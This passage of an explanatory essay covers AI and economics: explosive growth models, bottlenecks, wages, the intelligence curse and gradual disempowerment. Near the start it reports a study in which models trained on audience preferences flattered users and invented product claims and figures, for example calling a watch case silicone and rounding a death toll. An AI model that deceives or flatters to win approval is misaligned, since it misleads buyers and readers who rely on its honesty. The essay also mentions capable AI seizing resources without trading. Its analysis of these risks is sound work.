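In one case, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, it changed a death toll from "at least 78" to 80. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and the encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose in both models.

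Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. Dishonesty also did not always accompany success. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The experiment shows that training a model to appeal to an audience can make it less honest even when it is told to be honest, but it does not show that such training always has this effect.

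El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches by Llama, and the people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). So the training made the pitches more appealing to real people, though false claims may not have been the reason.

### Reputation, competition and regulation

The simulated audience never received the products, but a real buyer who finds that a watch case is not silicone can return it and leave a bad review. Reputation should therefore discourage lies that customers soon discover. It does less to discourage bad advice that they cannot check. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may never learn that a franker answer would have been better. Economists call such services credence goods, and car repairs are a standard example. Users noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update and complained, but a milder form might have lasted much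 longer.

Competition helps if people can recognise an honest chatbot and prefer it. In El and Zou's experiment, however, the audience always chose between two messages, and training on those choices taught the models to exaggerate. A company that refuses to train this way may lose customers to one that does, just as it may if it alone bears the alignment tax.

Regulation works best against plain falsehoods. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou think the invented claim about silicone could violate it. They consider "high-quality materials", a vaguer phrase from another pitch, a grey area. Flattery and populist rhetoric are even harder to regulate because they need not contain false statements.

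Advertising gives a chatbot company a further reason to steer its users. A subscriber who feels misled can cancel, but when advertisers provide the revenue, the company may earn more by recommending their products. Labels help users recognise a separate advertisement, but they do not help if the model has learned from clicks or purchases to slant its ordinary answers, which the company might not know. El and Zou's models became less truthful despite instructions to tell the truth, so a rule against manipulation would have to cover what companies reward in training as well as what they tell their models to do.

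## How fast could the economy grow, and what happens when human labor is no longer needed?

Dai's argument about giant firms assumes that AI does nearly all the work. It leaves open how fast such an economy could grow and how people would live in it. Both depend largely on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily producers can replace one input, such as labor, with another, such as machines. If AI can replace people in everything, output could grow very fast while wages collapse. If some essential work still needs people, growth will be slower, and employers will have to pay well for that work.

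### When AI does the research

In standard growth theory, living standards rise in the long run because people find new ideas. Economists often write this as

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more, and it is low if good ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ describes how much extra research effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.

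Research effort, R, depends on the number of researchers while people do the research, but if AI does it, better technology also increases R. Suppose R grows in proportion to the level of technology, A. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(φ+λ−1), so growth accelerates if φ + λ exceeds 1. If the sum is 1.2, the growth rate rises by about 15% each time technology doubles, and if it is 0.8, the growth rate falls by about 13%.

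Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same condition from a 1995 model by Charles Jones. When the sum exceeds 1, technology in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a date. The curve of progress can approach a vertical line only if the time one AI system takes to produce a better one shrinks towards zero, and training and testing a model always take some time.

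Research feedback alone looks too weak to make growth explode across the whole economy. When φ is below 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as λ/(1 − φ) > 1, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cite an estimate of only 0.32 for that ratio in the United States. They still find that growth would explode, because a richer economy can also build more machines and AI workers. In their model, growth accelerates even if doubling the stock of machines and AI workers raises output by only a little over 60%.

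Their second argument doesn't depend on new technology. They estimated that hardware able to do an average American worker's job would cost about $15,000, using 2023 prices and a rough figure for the computing power of the human brain. At that cost, an economy that invests a fifth of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. This assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain.

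### Why a few hard tasks matter

Both arguments require AI that can do nearly every kind of work. A hospital that automates its paperwork still needs someone to move patients, and more paperwork will not make up for a shortage of porters. Economists say tasks like these have an elasticity of substitution below 1.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and AI multiplies the output of some tasks by x while the amount of other work stays the same. If the automated tasks make up a share s of costs, total output is multiplied by 1/(s/x + 1 − s). This multiplier cannot exceed 1/(1 − s), however large x becomes.

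| Share of costs automated | 10 times the output on those tasks | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If all the workers who lost their jobs to automation moved to the remaining tasks, and were equally good at them, the limits in the last column would be much higher, at 4, 100 and 10,000. With an elasticity of 2, there is no limit. A hundredfold improvement on half of all tasks would then multiply output by about 30, even if nobody changed jobs.

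The last few tasks to be automated therefore matter more than the many before them. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit tenfold. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), several economists, including Jones, have found that such "weak links" hold growth back even when AI automates much of both production and research. The paper also describes another 2026 model, in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

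Physical work could be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its title partly from the observation that movements easy for humans are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. It builds on the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of bottleneck work, meaning work that the economy must either do more of or value ever more highly as output grows without limit. If some physical bottleneck tasks stay extremely expensive to automate, people will keep doing them. That conclusion depends on the model's unproven assumption that robots will remain poor or costly.

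### Forecasts and what they assume

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast only a small gain from AI over the following ten years. His estimate left out techniques that researchers had not yet invented, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They think regulation could prevent it, but probably only if countries coordinated for a long time.

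*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the point at which AI contributes as much research effort as people do, and assumes that AI's effective research workforce then grows about fivefold each year. Although ideas become much harder to find in this model, productivity rises about 50-fold in a decade, as much as it would in 300 years at the usual pace. The calculation assumes that extra thinking translates into technology at the historical rate, even though running experiments and building factories take time.

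A software-driven takeoff is a narrower possibility, in which AI improves AI software so quickly that AI's abilities soon far exceed humans' without more computer chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the score, and they assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

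Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. That figure is probably too high, but even so, it works out to only about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points that models had gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough. However, they think it has been getting stronger, and an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the effect of the latest point.

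Newer evidence points towards faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative so that competitors would not see it.

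METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. In one model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling both labor and compute doubles it.

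The same relationship determines whether a software-driven takeoff is possible. If researchers need more computing power to test more ideas, a shortage of chips will soon limit AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, the estimate was near zero, meaning that extra labor is almost useless without extra compute. The estimate depends on the economic model used, so it does not settle the question.

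A company also needs AI that is both cheaper to run and more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares cheaper AI to population growth, since it lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If those AI researchers still cannot do some essential part of the work, people become the bottleneck. If they become more capable but no cheaper, growth in the paper's model slows because the number of AI researchers stays fixed.

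Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at Forethought, thinks the METR assessment rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, since extra labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) still considers it plausible that compute will hold progress back later, and writes that a takeoff "could go either way". He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if it does not keep accelerating. His view seems a fair reading of evidence from one company over about a year.

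### Why falling loss is not economic growth

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. The figures cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies could use the measure to set shared safety standards. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

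AI doing research may be one reason for the recent slope. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) suggested another explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and the delayed improvements then arrived together. In that case the slope would partly reflect catching up and might not last. Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small.

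Even a lasting acceleration in this measure would not mean that the economy was accelerating. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more useful. Economic output also depends on whether businesses adopt AI and whether it can do the tasks that limit them. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. AI research would then accelerate while the rest of the economy grew much as before.

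### What machines would do to wages

Comparative advantage is the usual reason for thinking that people will still have work. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If machine time is scarce, the machine should write and the person should cook.

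This does not guarantee that the cook can live on the pay. If an hour of machine time costs $200, a machine-cooked meal costs $20, ignoring ingredients, and a person who cooks one meal an hour can earn up to $20 an hour. Once manufacturers have built so many machines that an hour costs $5, the same meal costs $0.50, and the person's wage for cooking cannot stay above $0.50 an hour.

Cheap machines would lower many prices too, so $0.50 might buy much more than it does now. But machines cannot produce land, and their owners would bid against households for land and energy. People with jobs could therefore be unable to afford rent, even if things like entertainment were cheap.

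The wage limit applies only where buyers do not care who does the work. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described a "relational sector" in which human involvement is part of what people pay for. A clinic might automate a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis while patients still pay for a person to explain the results and comfort them. In an experiment with real money, Imas and his colleagues found that people valued an art print much more if a person had made it. The human-made print lost much of its value when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies did not affect the value of an AI-made one.

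Philip Trammell, who took part in the same interview, expects this demand to be too small to keep most income flowing to workers. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that once machines supplied enough yurts, yogurt and transport, people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, industry invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. If AI keeps inventing goods that need no human labor, the labor share (the fraction of national income paid for work) could fall towards zero. But if people soon have enough of those goods, they may spend most of their extra income on one another's services.

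Nobody has the data to choose between these cases. Imas wants job-by-job surveys of how much more people would pay for human service, but even those could not measure demand for products that do not exist yet.

Employment has shown little sign of collapse so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Imas told Patel that the US employment rate for people of prime working age was the highest on record apart from the peak in 2000. The labor share is still around 60%. These figures come from a period when AI mostly works alongside people, so they are weak evidence about the effects of AI that can replace people.

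A slow decline may also be hard to see in employment figures. Telephone companies replaced their operators gradually between 1920 and 1940, and Imas says the operators found other work, but at lower pay.

### Owning the machines

A lower labor share need not make people poorer if they own the machines or receive part of the proceeds. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the labor share falls from 60% to 5%, total wages fall from 60 to 50. A tax of 1% of output would make up the loss.

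Redistribution is harder if AI replaces workers without being much cheaper. Patel asked about a period in which many people lose their jobs but the economy hasn't grown enough to compensate them easily. Trammell thought this possible but unlikely to last, since technology good enough to replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow quickly. A government might still struggle to identify who had lost work because of AI, or to justify paying a former software engineer more than many people earn in full-time jobs.

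### Is AGI labor or capital?

Some AI safety researchers think economics training makes all this harder to see. Economists usually class AI as capital, like a factory machine, and expect capital to make workers more productive. An AGI could start companies, learn new jobs and invent things, which makes it more like a growing population of workers. Larger populations have not run out of useful things to do, and products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of them. If both patterns held for AGI, each fall in its cost would lead to more uses, more production and a further fall.

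Supply and demand in such a market can balance at every moment while both keep growing, so the critics overstate their point when they say, as they sometimes do, that it could have no equilibrium. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow the process. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will have these abilities, which economists cannot settle with growth theory. The critics' more serious point is that models of trade assume secure property. A very capable AI that did not share human goals, or a government using an obedient one, might take what it wanted without trading. In 2026 Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly criticised economists for writing about the world after AGI as if its basic structure would stay the same.

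### Would governments still serve people?

The 1% tax works only if a government chooses to collect it and share it out. Governments now depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and skilled work, so they have a practical reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to their complaints. Workers can also strike. If AI did the work and a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government could ignore most of its population and lose little.

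Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the intelligence curse, by analogy with the resource curse, in which rulers who live on oil revenue have less reason to invest in their citizens. Kulveit and his co-authors use the broader term gradual disempowerment for the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. Both could happen without an AI rebelling. Each company or ministry could replace people simply to cut costs, and those that refused would lose out to competitors, much as a developer does when it alone pays for safety. The giant organisations Dai predicted would make matters worse by leaving people fewer employers and rulers to turn to.

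Pensioners are an awkward case for this argument. They produce little that governments need, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the revenue. Both cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast the economic conditions in which they developed. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needed its people's labor. No country has yet shown that voting rights survive when almost nobody's work is needed, not even the work of the police and soldiers who would otherwise enforce an order to cancel an election.

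Faster change could make people either safer or less safe. Imas told Patel that a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would be a national emergency, and governments showed during the COVID-19 pandemic that they could pay people quickly. A gradual loss of good jobs might never prompt such a response. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they might use to capture institutions before anyone could stop them. People would be safer if they secured legal claims to income from AI, and control over the forces that protect those claims, before employers and governments stopped needing their work.
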